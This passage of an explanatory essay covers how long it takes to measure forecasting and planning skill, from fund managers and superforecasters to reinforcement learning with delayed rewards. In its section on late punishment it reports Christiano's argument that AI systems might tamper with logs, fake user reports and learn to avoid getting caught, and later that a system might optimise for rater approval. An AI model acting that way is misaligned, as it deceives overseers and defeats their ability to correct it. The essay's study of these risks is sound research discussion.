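Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, think alpha is the wrong measure of a manager's skill. When a manager does well, investors send more money, and it is harder to find good investments for $10 billion than for $40 million. Alpha then shrinks even though the manager is as good as before. So they multiply the fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the size of the fund, and call the result value added.

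One example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, and in his last five by 0.2% a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. He seems to have become less skilled if judged by alpha, the return above the benchmark, but his value added, which is alpha multiplied by the fund's assets, rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

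On this measure, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years. In a 2013 draft, Berk and van Binsbergen attributed about half of this value to cheap diversification and half to choosing stocks and timing the market. They also found that the fees a manager collects today predict later performance, so investors may know things about managers that returns alone don't show.

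Value added better describes what a manager is worth, but telling skill from luck takes just as long. If a fund stays the same size, multiplying by that size scales skill and luck equally, so a manager with an alpha of 2% and a volatility of 6% still needs 36 years of results.

Economists have found stronger persistence in venture capital, where firms raise funds to buy stakes in young companies. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar reported in 2005 that firms whose funds beat their rivals' tended to do so again with their next fund. But a fund can take ten years or more to pay out, and the firm usually raises its next one long before then. When later researchers used only the results available at the time of that fundraising, persistence largely disappeared for buyout funds, which buy established companies, but remained in venture capital. Some of the remaining persistence may not come from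 skill at picking companies, because founders seek out investors who have already backed a famous success.

### Three hundred and thirty-six questions

Forecasters can build up a record faster than fund managers because they can answer a hundred unrelated questions in a year. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

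(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some researchers double the score, which makes no important difference.

Take events that each have a true 30% chance of happening. One forecaster says 30% every time and another says 40%:

| | Event happens (30%) | Event doesn't happen (70%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
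| Says 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The better forecaster leads by 0.01 on average. On any one question, though, the better forecaster either gains 0.07 or loses 0.13, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.092. The formula for fund managers works here with questions in place of years:

(2 × 0.0917 ÷ 0.01)² = 336 questions

For an 80% chance of telling the two apart, they would have to answer about 660. If d is the size of the worse forecaster's error, the general formula is

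n = 4t² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

so halving the error quadruples the number of questions. A forecaster who is 20 points off stands out after 84. On 38 questions, the number resolved by mid-2025 in the existential-risk tournament that *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers, the error would have to be about 30 points. The questions must also be independent, and twenty questions about one election are closer to one result than to twenty.

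By this formula, the flood adviser's skill would take a very long time to measure. Suppose the adviser correctly puts the chance of a flood over the barrier's design level at 1% a year, and a rival says 2%. Separating their Brier scores at a t-statistic of 2 would take about 1,600 years of results from one river, or 32 years from fifty independent rivers.

### Finding good forecasters sooner

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's win to training people to avoid common biases, having them work in teams and prediction markets, combining forecasts better, and putting the best forecasters together in elite teams.

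The organizers chose those "superforecasters" by results, picking the top 2% after thousands of people had answered more than 100 questions over a season of about nine months (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in their book *Superforecasting* that about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the next year. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2% would have kept it.

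A hundred questions could do this, though the example above needed 336, partly because the best and the average forecaster are often more than 10 points apart. The organizers also compared people on the same questions, so nobody gained an advantage from easier ones, and they only needed to collect a group with far more skill than the crowd, even if they misjudged some individuals. However, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), who studied 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions, point out that the plain Brier score rewards people for forecasting late, when more of the answer is already known.

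Nine months is too long to wait for some purposes, and questions that resolve in twenty years can't be scored that soon. A faster method is to use the crowd's average forecast in place of the missing answer and score each person by their squared distance from it. In the example, if the crowd's average is 30%, the good forecaster scores 0 and the other scores 0.01 on the first question, because the score no longer depends on whether the event happened. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, use scoring before questions resolve to find good forecasters sooner.

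However, scoring forecasters against the crowd makes the crowd's mistakes part of the grade. If the crowd says 37% when the truth is 30%, a forecaster who says 40% scores better than one who says 30%. Such errors average out over many questions if they go in both directions. But a forecaster who sees something the crowd consistently misses gets a worse score for being right, much as an overseer under MONA would mark down a brilliant move in Go. People who know they will be paid for matching the crowd also have a reason to guess what it will say instead of thinking about the question.

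Other shortcuts don't use forecasts. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) uses short tests that adjust their difficulty to the person, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared more than 40 possible signs of skill. Past accuracy was generally the strongest sign, followed by agreement with the crowd, behavior on the forecasting site (such as how often people update), and tests of reasoning and personality. Expertise, including what is on a person's résumé, came last, so a council that wants an adviser who can predict is using the weakest of the five kinds of sign if it hires on credentials.

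### AI forecasters and AI traders

The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards that compare AI systems with very good human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. For the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

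An earlier post, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that the superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead. By the formula above, it would take about 200 questions, each with a true chance of 30%, to show a lead of that size, and about 2,000 to show a lead one-tenth as large. The closer AI systems come to the best people, the longer it takes to establish who is ahead. "Statistically indistinguishable" can therefore mean that the two are equal or that the gap is too small to detect with the data available.

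*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market prices the benchmark shows them. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

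Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested which of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, had beaten the price they were given. As of August 11, 442 had done significantly worse, and none had done significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Without the correction, two had done significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. That is about as many as chance would produce among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse. But other people had singled out those two before the test, so their results are better evidence of skill than if they had been picked from the top of the list afterward. The superforecasters' edge rests on only 57 resolved questions.

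The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots and professionals on fresh questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply that luck alone could easily move the result by six points either way. If the true gap were 0.26 points, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions to confirm it at a t-statistic of 2. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. On August 20, a bot was leading Metaculus's summer cup, which is open to both bots and humans (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

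Testing an AI on past questions would supply thousands of results in an afternoon, but the answers tend to leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes cases where the AI can deduce the answer by logic alone. If a test built in 2026 includes only questions that already have answers, and one asks whether something will happen before 2040, the answer must be yes, because the question would otherwise still be open. The reliable method is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes.

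Trading gives AI systems a score that nobody can leak in advance, but the score is very noisy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander reported founders' claims of trading gains and remarked that one of them could be luck. Suppose twenty AI systems with no skill trade for three months in a market where their annual volatility is 40%. Luck would typically move each result by about 20 percentage points, and the best of the twenty would finish 37 points ahead of the benchmark on average. A system that could beat the market by 20% a year, which almost no one can, would need 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2 at that volatility. A trader that places thousands of small, unrelated bets could show its skill much sooner, but its record would be weak evidence of its judgment on any large bet.

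Alexander also thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) asks how they will do on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The forecasts for the council's two options, building the barrier and moving the houses, are conditional too, and only the forecast for the option it picks can ever get a Brier score.

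## Whether AI can be trained on results that take years

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, observing the results, and strengthening the behavior that worked. This takes many rounds, which is practical for games and programming problems, where results come in seconds or hours. Training a system this way to advise cities about floods would be far too slow, because each round would require advising real cities and waiting to see what happened to them.

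In each round of training, the system acts and the developers use the results to update it. They can't gather all the results at the start, because those would show only how the first version's choices turned out, and a better version makes different choices. Developers therefore limit how far one round can change the system. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, trained a language model to play Freeciv, a computer game about building an empire. Their method stopped encouraging a choice once it had become 1.28 times as likely as when the system made it. At that pace, a good choice that the system makes 1% of the time needs 16 rounds to reach 50%.

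If each round has to wait five years for results, 16 rounds take 80 years and 20 take a century. Liu and colleagues used 48 rounds, which would take 240 years.

Running more tasks at once doesn't shorten the wait for results. The Freeciv system played 64 games in each round. A developer who advised 6,400 cities at once instead of 64 would cut the noise in the average result to a tenth, and rare good ideas would have more chances to turn up. But the developer would still complete only one round in five years.

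Starting a new batch of cities every month, without waiting for the last one to finish, doesn't help much either. Results would arrive monthly after the first five years, but they would come from a version of the system that was five years old. Testing an idea that builds on an earlier lesson would take another five years, so a century would still allow only twenty lessons that each build on the one before.

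If results took five years to arrive, many of their lessons would be useless by then. Results that came in today would be about advice from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The developers would have replaced the system several times since, and they would be correcting mistakes that the current one may not make. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) describe a mild form of this problem in *Learning What to Investigate Next*. When they trained AI research agents at Meta, the model could change while an agent was partway through a task. Their method skips any word in an agent's old decision that the current model would be much more or much less likely to choose than the old model was. With a five-year gap, it would skip nearly everything. They warn that outdated results may become a much bigger problem when a single investigation lasts hours or days, which they haven't tried.

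### How much one result can teach

A five-year project involves thousands of decisions, and at the end there may be a single grade. Working out which decisions earned it is called credit assignment. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many episodes a system needs when it sees only the total score at the end. Leaving out smaller factors, their method needs about

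C × H³ ÷ ε²

episodes, where H is the number of steps in each episode, ε is how far from the best possible behavior the system may end up, and C measures how hard it is to explore the task. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the episodes by eight, and going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies them by a thousand.

That is what one method can guarantee, and a better method might need fewer episodes. But Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task that no method can learn efficiently from the total reward alone. The reward depends on d features of the situation. If the system gets a grade at each step, the number of episodes it needs grows with the square of d, so doubling d quadruples it. If the system gets only the total, the number grows exponentially, so doubling d squares it. They designed this task to be hard. On easier tasks, a grade at the end can be nearly as good as one at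 every step, but nobody knows whether city planning is one of them.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how few bits of information a language model gets from each result. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model that learns by predicting existing text can gain up to 16 bits from each token (a word or piece of a word) early in training, and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model writes a long chain of tokens and then gets one bit at most. Ord put this at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for the first reasoning models, and less than one per million for tasks that take a person an hour or two, which is about a million times less information than predicting text gives for the same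 computing.

A result gives a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of success is p, the information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits when the system succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time. An adviser whose barriers nearly always hold would learn almost nothing from each one that did.

Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who calls one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make progress" when the aim is a system that can run month-long projects. Ord notes that his own figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything a page of text could teach it. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment. Developers can give partial marks too, though he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from them.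 Reinforcement learning has clearly worked for hard mathematics and programming, where a developer can run millions of attempts. Learning so little per attempt matters most where attempts are scarce, as they are for five-year projects.

### Whether a good planner needs the practice

Joe Carlsmith (2025) drew the same conclusion about business strategies and cancer cures in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which examines whether AI could take over research on making AI safe. Carlsmith, a philosopher and former senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, accepted that you can eventually measure whether a strategy made money. But training on such distant results takes a lot of "serial time", which more computers can't shorten, and there are few examples to train on.

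Byrnes, who proposed the reward button, disagreed in the comments and thinks Carlsmith has too narrow an idea of reinforcement learning. He wrote that people went to the moon with the same brains they had been using for millennia, without training on moon landings first. He added that Carlsmith's argument would also prove that nobody could decide to make $1 billion and then do it.

Carlsmith and Byrnes disagree about where the skill of planning comes from. Carlsmith has in mind a system that learns to plan from the rewards, which takes many rounds, while Byrnes has in mind one that can already plan and only needs a goal. The moon landing partly supports Byrnes, since nobody needed twenty failed landings to learn how to do it. But NASA's engineers had fired their engines on test stands, flown rockets without crews, and practiced docking in Earth orbit, so they had thousands of quick results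 on individual parts of the mission. A city choosing between a barrier and moving houses can test fewer parts of its plan beforehand. The billionaires are even weaker evidence, because a great many people set out to get rich, and some would succeed by luck.

Carlsmith has granted that if today's methods prove inadequate for sophisticated work, whatever replaces them may invalidate his assumptions. He also pointed out that judging a long-term plan is a short task, which someone could do "over five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy". Training on such judgments would remove the wait for results, provided that the judge knows which plans work. Developers have tried to get that knowledge from the past, from simulations, and from their own forecasts.

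### Questions that already have answers

Developers can score a language model's forecasts without waiting by asking about events that happened after they finished collecting its training text, since they already know the outcomes. Forecasts don't change what happened, so developers can use the same events to score every new version of the system, and a hundred rounds of forecasting and scoring can take a few days.

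Training this way has improved forecasts in two studies. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve a language model's Brier score by 27%, after which the model forecast better than one seven times its size. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had its system research and forecast 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket, each on several dates before it was settled. The paper's Brier score adds up the errors on every possible answer, and spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. Training improved the system's score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with a much stronger commercial model.

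Forecasting on several dates also makes each result more useful for training. A version trained on the same events, but with only one forecast date for each, scored 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, improving the score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days.

Ye and colleagues also tried letting the system keep a notebook from one date to the next, and it did slightly worse. They think this is because they rewarded each date separately, so the system got no reward for writing notes that improved later forecasts. The same credit assignment problem arises here over a few weeks instead of five years.

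AI can be trained to forecast with questions about events already reported in the news, but the questions must not reveal the answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles, because waiting for new events was too slow. Even after a first round of filtering, over 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for answers in the questions. After thorough cleaning, 52,183 questions remained, and a small model trained on them matched much larger ones.

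Systems that search the web have a worse problem. Researchers commonly limit the search to pages from before the question opened, but later information still gets through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google on 393 old questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. One question, opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023.

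On 93 questions where a date-filtered search had still returned pages containing later information, a model that read those pages had a Brier score of 0.11. When it read only clean pages, it scored 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time. A developer who trusted the date filter would have thought the system an excellent forecaster. Later information appeared on 27% of pages for questions from 2025 and 46% for questions from 2021, so the problem is worst for the long-range questions that a developer of strategic advisers would most want.

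*FutureSim* (2026) reduces the leaks by replaying the news of early 2026 from a fixed archive, and *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) adds a language model that screens out pages from after the cutoff. But neither removes what a model learned in training. To ask a fair ten-year question whose answer we know today, a developer needs a model trained on nothing from after about 2016.

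In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built one model for each year from 2013 to 2024, training each only on text that existed at the time. Their best model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension. Ordinary models scored 69.2% at the same size and 58.5% at a quarter of the size. Going further back is possible but harder. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on text up to that year, and mentions another team's model that contained information about a president in 1936 although its training text should have ended in 1930.

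These models are too weak to advise a city, and more computing may change that, but other limits would remain. There may be thousands of ten-year questions from 2014, but the same pandemic fell within the period they all cover, so they contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Historical records can be used to score forecasts but not strategies. If a city built a barrier in 1990 and the system would have advised moving the houses, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the city had moved them. Holland's missing comparison is therefore a problem in old data as much as in new. Chandak and colleagues left out even long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

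### Replaying a game

A simulation can supply the missing comparison, since a developer can go back to the same moment and try the other choice. Liu and colleagues did this with the strategy game Freeciv. The game's running score for each player is an unreliable early grade, because a player who invests for later may be behind at turn 50 and ahead at the end. When they compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games, the position with the higher current score led to the worse result in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. In Freeciv it was 26%.

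These pairs are called scoreboard traps, and leading language models also fell for them. When asked which of two Freeciv positions would end better, the models were right on only 26% to 34% of the traps, where random guessing would get 50%. They were right on 77% to 82% of the other pairs, so they were mostly picking whichever position was ahead. Warning them that scores could mislead hardly helped.

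To build a judge, the researchers then saved positions, had the game's built-in players finish the game several times from each one, and averaged the final scores. A small language model trained on 10,800 pairs of positions, labeled with how the games had ended, got 77.5% of the traps right. The researchers also trained two otherwise identical judges, one on replayed results and one on a leading model's judgments of the same pairs. The first got 61% of the traps right. The second got 39% because it had learned the leading model's mistake.

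Next they used the better judge to reward a system that was learning to play. They trained it first on the last 20 turns of the game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. The table shows how many points the final score rose in each stage for each kind of reward.

| Turns left | Final score only | Current score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
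| 80 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 120 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

The judge was by far the best option with 80 turns left, when traps were common. It didn't help near the start, because it couldn't yet tell good positions from bad ones, and it wasn't needed near the end. Starting with the current or final score as the reward and switching to the judge at about turn 35 added a little over 5 points in the last stage.

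The trained players were about equally good, however. Over full games, the untrained system averaged 7.4 points. Training on the final score alone raised the average to 23.2, on the current score to 23.3, on the best mixture with the judge to 23.4, and on the judge alone to 21.3. The study is therefore strong evidence that replayed futures can teach a model to look beyond the current score, but weak evidence that this makes it a better player.

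The Freeciv result also depended on conditions that don't exist in a city. Freeciv's rules are exactly known, and a computer can finish a game as many times as needed. When the researchers tested the judge under a different set of Freeciv rules, its accuracy on traps fell from 77.5% to 59.2%, and the real world differs from any simulation more than those two sets of rules differ from each other. An engineer can learn a lot about a flood wall by simulating the river thousands of times, but nobody can use simulation in the same way to learn which families would leave, what they would do next, and whether voters would accept it.

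### Giving credit before the end

Where nobody can replay the future, a developer can train a model to forecast how much progress is still to come and use changes in the forecast to share out credit. Samanta and colleagues did this for AI agents that carry out research projects. At each decision, the agent chooses what to investigate next or stops. If r is the immediate gain from an investigation, and V is the forecast of all the improvement still to come, the credit for the decision begins with

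r + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose an experiment improves nothing but rules out a popular explanation, raising the forecast from 0.2 to 0.35. The decision to run it earns 0.15. Another experiment raises the score by 0.1 but leads into a dead end, and the forecast falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The decision to run that one earns −0.1, which is the 0.1 gain minus the 0.2 drop in the forecast. Grading on immediate results would wrongly rank the second experiment above the first.

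The forecaster still needs results because it learns from finished projects, but it may need fewer of them in a new field if it has already learned from others. After seeing five projects in the new field, a forecaster trained on other fields made clearly smaller errors than one without that training. The Freeciv judge also needed fresh results. As the player improved, the judge could no longer use its reference positions to distinguish among the player's good positions, so Liu and colleagues had to keep replacing them with positions from recently finished games.

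Samanta and colleagues also compared two kinds of reward. One was a proxy, the improvement in a score that the agent could see while it worked. The other was a pass or fail on a final evaluation that it never saw. They judged every agent by the final evaluation, and these are the numbers of tasks solved out of 100:

| | Untrained | Trained on final result | Trained on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas | 50 | 65 | 60 |
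| Finding physical laws | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Finding causal networks | 76 | 56 | 48 |

In a fourth field, designing neural networks, the agent trained on the proxy won 58 of 100 comparisons against the untrained agent and 49 of 100 against the agent trained on the final result. So the two kinds of training worked about equally well, which is encouraging when the final result takes too long to arrive. But with 100 tasks, most of these differences are small enough to be luck. The clearest change is the fall in performance on causal networks. It happened with both rewards, so the proxy can't be the whole explanation. An agent trained on proxies in the other three fields solved 84 of the causal tasks, more than the agent trained directly on those tasks.

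The researchers say their results don't show when training on a proxy can be expected to improve the final result. They could check whether it did because their final evaluation was ready as soon as the agent finished. A developer whose final results take five years would have only proxy scores until then, with no final results to compare them with.

### What late punishment teaches

Late results can still be useful for catching cheating, and developers will be tempted to train on them. Christiano has argued that this could be dangerous. His example is an AI system that writes software for a business. Its developers could judge the code by reading it, or they could run it and see what users say in the first hour. They would learn more by running it, but training on the results also rewards a system for hiding evidence of trouble, for example by altering the logs or faking user reports.

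Some of that tampering will come to light months later, when customers leave or the bills don't add up. Developers could then label those cases as bad behavior and train the system not to repeat them. Christiano pointed out that the system could learn from this either not to tamper or not to tamper in any way that people would later catch. If it learned the latter, it would have to care about what people find out long after its task is over, so its developers would have given it long-term goals when they only wanted an hour of good programming.

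Developers could end up selecting for systems with long-term goals even if nobody trained on the late discoveries of tampering directly. Christiano imagined that 5% of systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever they can and get caught, so developers drop them and keep the others. Starting from 100 systems, if each round of discoveries removed half of the remaining short-term ones, about 3 of the 95 would be left after five rounds, along with all 5 long-term ones.

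Christiano gave a 40% chance, which he called a wild guess, that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly today's methods. One critic replied that companies would notice, because an AI that fakes its results hurts the company using it, as a dishonest accountant would. Christiano agreed about the harm, but he thought a company could quickly train away any problem common enough to affect its profits, and that this quick fix would teach the system to avoid getting caught.

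Christiano compares this to overfitting, where a model learns the examples it trained on instead of the general rule. The usual defense is to keep some examples out of training and use them only for testing. Developers could do this with cases of tampering discovered late, though they would have to resist training on the ones that embarrassed them most. There would be few cases to test on, and a system that had learned to look beyond the period the test covers would pass it.

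## Whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones

Developers could avoid the wait for late results if an AI system learned to reason on tasks with quick feedback and then used the same reasoning where feedback is slow. People do something like this when, for example, a hydrologist trains on textbook problems that a teacher marks within a week, and a city later trusts their advice about a river. Byrnes's remark that people reached the moon without training on moon landings relies on the same idea.

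Ngo argued in his exchange with Christiano that skill on short tasks would carry over to long ones. He agreed that developers can hardly train a system on real tasks that take years to resolve, and expected them to train it on quick tasks until it reasoned well and then give it slow ones. Christiano feared that such a system would pursue easily measured goals. Ngo saw little reason why it should, since people who enter a new field with only spoken instructions soon grasp what the work is for and don't just pursue what is easiest to measure.

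He also argued that the long version of a task is usually a different task. Someone could reduce reported crime for ten minutes by leaving the phone off the hook, but that wouldn't help reduce it over ten years. A system therefore couldn't simply apply what it had learned on the short version to the long one. It could still use the habit of following instructions, which it would have practiced on every task and which doesn't favor measurable goals.

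Christiano thought a system might well learn to plan further ahead than it ever had in training, though he called this an open empirical question. He pointed out that going from one-second tasks to one-month tasks already lengthens them by six orders of magnitude, while going from a month to two years adds only about one more. He worried about the goal the system would learn along with the skill. It might learn to do what its instructions mean, or to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. Both kinds of system behave almost identically on quick tasks that people can judge well.

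They would behave differently as the flood adviser. One would look for the best protection for the city. The other would write the memo the council liked best. If it also worked for the council over the next decade, it would use its planning skill to keep the councillors satisfied with the barrier, so better long-range planning would make it worse for the city.

Ngo replied that a system in training sees instructions constantly and knows little about how people grade it, so it would more naturally learn to do what people ask. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in the grading. Ngo also suggested checking systems in ways that nobody had trained them on. Researchers could spend years studying a system's effects in use, and a system that did well would probably not be simply seeking high ratings.

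Christiano expected developers to keep trying systems until one passed the longer checks too. In his example, people train a system on their verdicts after a week, check it against their verdicts after a year, and care about their verdicts after a century. He thought a system could well pass the one-year check and still go wrong later. He put the chance that people would get sk on short tasks to carry over as intended, if they really tried, between 25% and 75%. Neither of them had an experiment to settle the question. A ten-year check can't settle it either if a system that carries over as intended and one that later goes wrong would both pass.

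### How much intelligence helps with long plans

Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that planning skill might carry over to long tasks and still be worth less on them. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from a strategy for a company or a country, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that the further ahead a plan extends, the less it gains from extra skill at processing information.

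Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. When forecasting the next few days, an elaborate computer model does much better than simple rules. Further out, its forecasts drift toward the seasonal average, and a simple rule does about as well. They think companies and countries become unpredictable in much the same way, because so many people are reacting to one another. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive, which would have little advantage over a human one with good AI advisers.

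Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. Those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast, accurate reasoning were the key to leading a large organization, leaders would come from the top one in a thousand.

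Christiano thought this was the weakest part of their essay. The tests measure one of several abilities that are only loosely related, so the best executives need not have the highest scores. Experience also matters, and boards sometimes choose badly. He thought that chief executives' high pay and ability to move between companies suggested that their abilities make a large difference. He agreed that AI would probably have its greatest relative advantage on short, well-defined tasks, but it could still be better than people at long plans.

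A small improvement in judgment can also be worth a lot when the decision is large. Suppose the right strategy is worth $1 billion more to a company than the wrong one. An adviser who raises the chance of choosing the right one from 50% to 52% adds $20 million on average, although hardly anyone could detect the improvement.

The weather comparison is also less discouraging than it looks, because many long-term plans only require knowing how often something happens. Nobody can say whether the flood adviser's river will overflow in March 2060, but knowing that it has a 1% chance of flooding each year is enough to plan a barrier. One reader of the essay objected to classing science as a short task. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't clear that the outline would work until Grigori Perelman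 turned it into a proof.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The best evidence from humans is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each country on a list was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. They asked the 1997 group the same about changes to national borders, including secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

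Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border conflicts. The table compares the specialists in each subject with everyone else, using Brier scores, where lower is better. It also shows the score someone would have got by giving every case the same probability of change, equal to the share of cases that actually changed in that period. That is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known the share in advance.

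| | Specialists | Others | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the others at telling which countries would go nuclear. They had given the countries that did an average 25-year chance of 72%, compared with 52% from the others, and the countries that didn't 9%, compared with 13%. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage for any forecast period.

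A follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well the forecasts separated the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the others fell from 0.93 to 0.89. The specialists' advantage therefore grew with the time horizon, the opposite of what Barak and Edelman would expect. The border forecasts fit their argument better, since everyone's scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

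The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the results, suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs certain technology, money and a reason to defy other governments, and specialists knew which countries had them. Borders change for many reasons, and few people know the politics of Sri Lanka, Canada and Iraq equally well. Treisman also said that the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes a democracy is easier to predict in the distant future than in the near future.

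This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train on quick feedback. None of the specialists could have learned from a long series of 25-year forecasts, but they had learned engineering, history and politics, where a teacher or colleague can correct mistakes quickly, and that knowledge was useful for 25-year forecasts. The five-year results were also consistent with the later ones, because the nuclear specialists were already slightly ahead and the border specialists were not. But only one country in the sample, Pakistan, went nuclear within five years of a forecast, so nobody could have relied on those early results at the time.

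Some of the reasoning needed for long forecasts is also easy to teach, such as how a constant risk, like that of the flood, adds up over the years. Most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. Proliferation specialists came closest to the right figures, but across both subjects the difference between specialists and others could have been due to chance.

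Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their study. The groups were small, and expertise was self-reported. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. One can add that the nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and that India and Pakistan held their tests in the same month. The statistical test treats the forecasts as 126 separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

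The specialists' better score was also partly luck. In 1997 they gave an average chance of 5% to a nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, and would have scored worse if one had. The two groups gave almost the same chance of a nuclear war by 2097, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record barely changes the estimate.

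### Who is right about 2100

The same difficulty affects a much larger study, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity's survival, including what might happen by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that people who make such forecasts get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good proxies for the long-run outcome.

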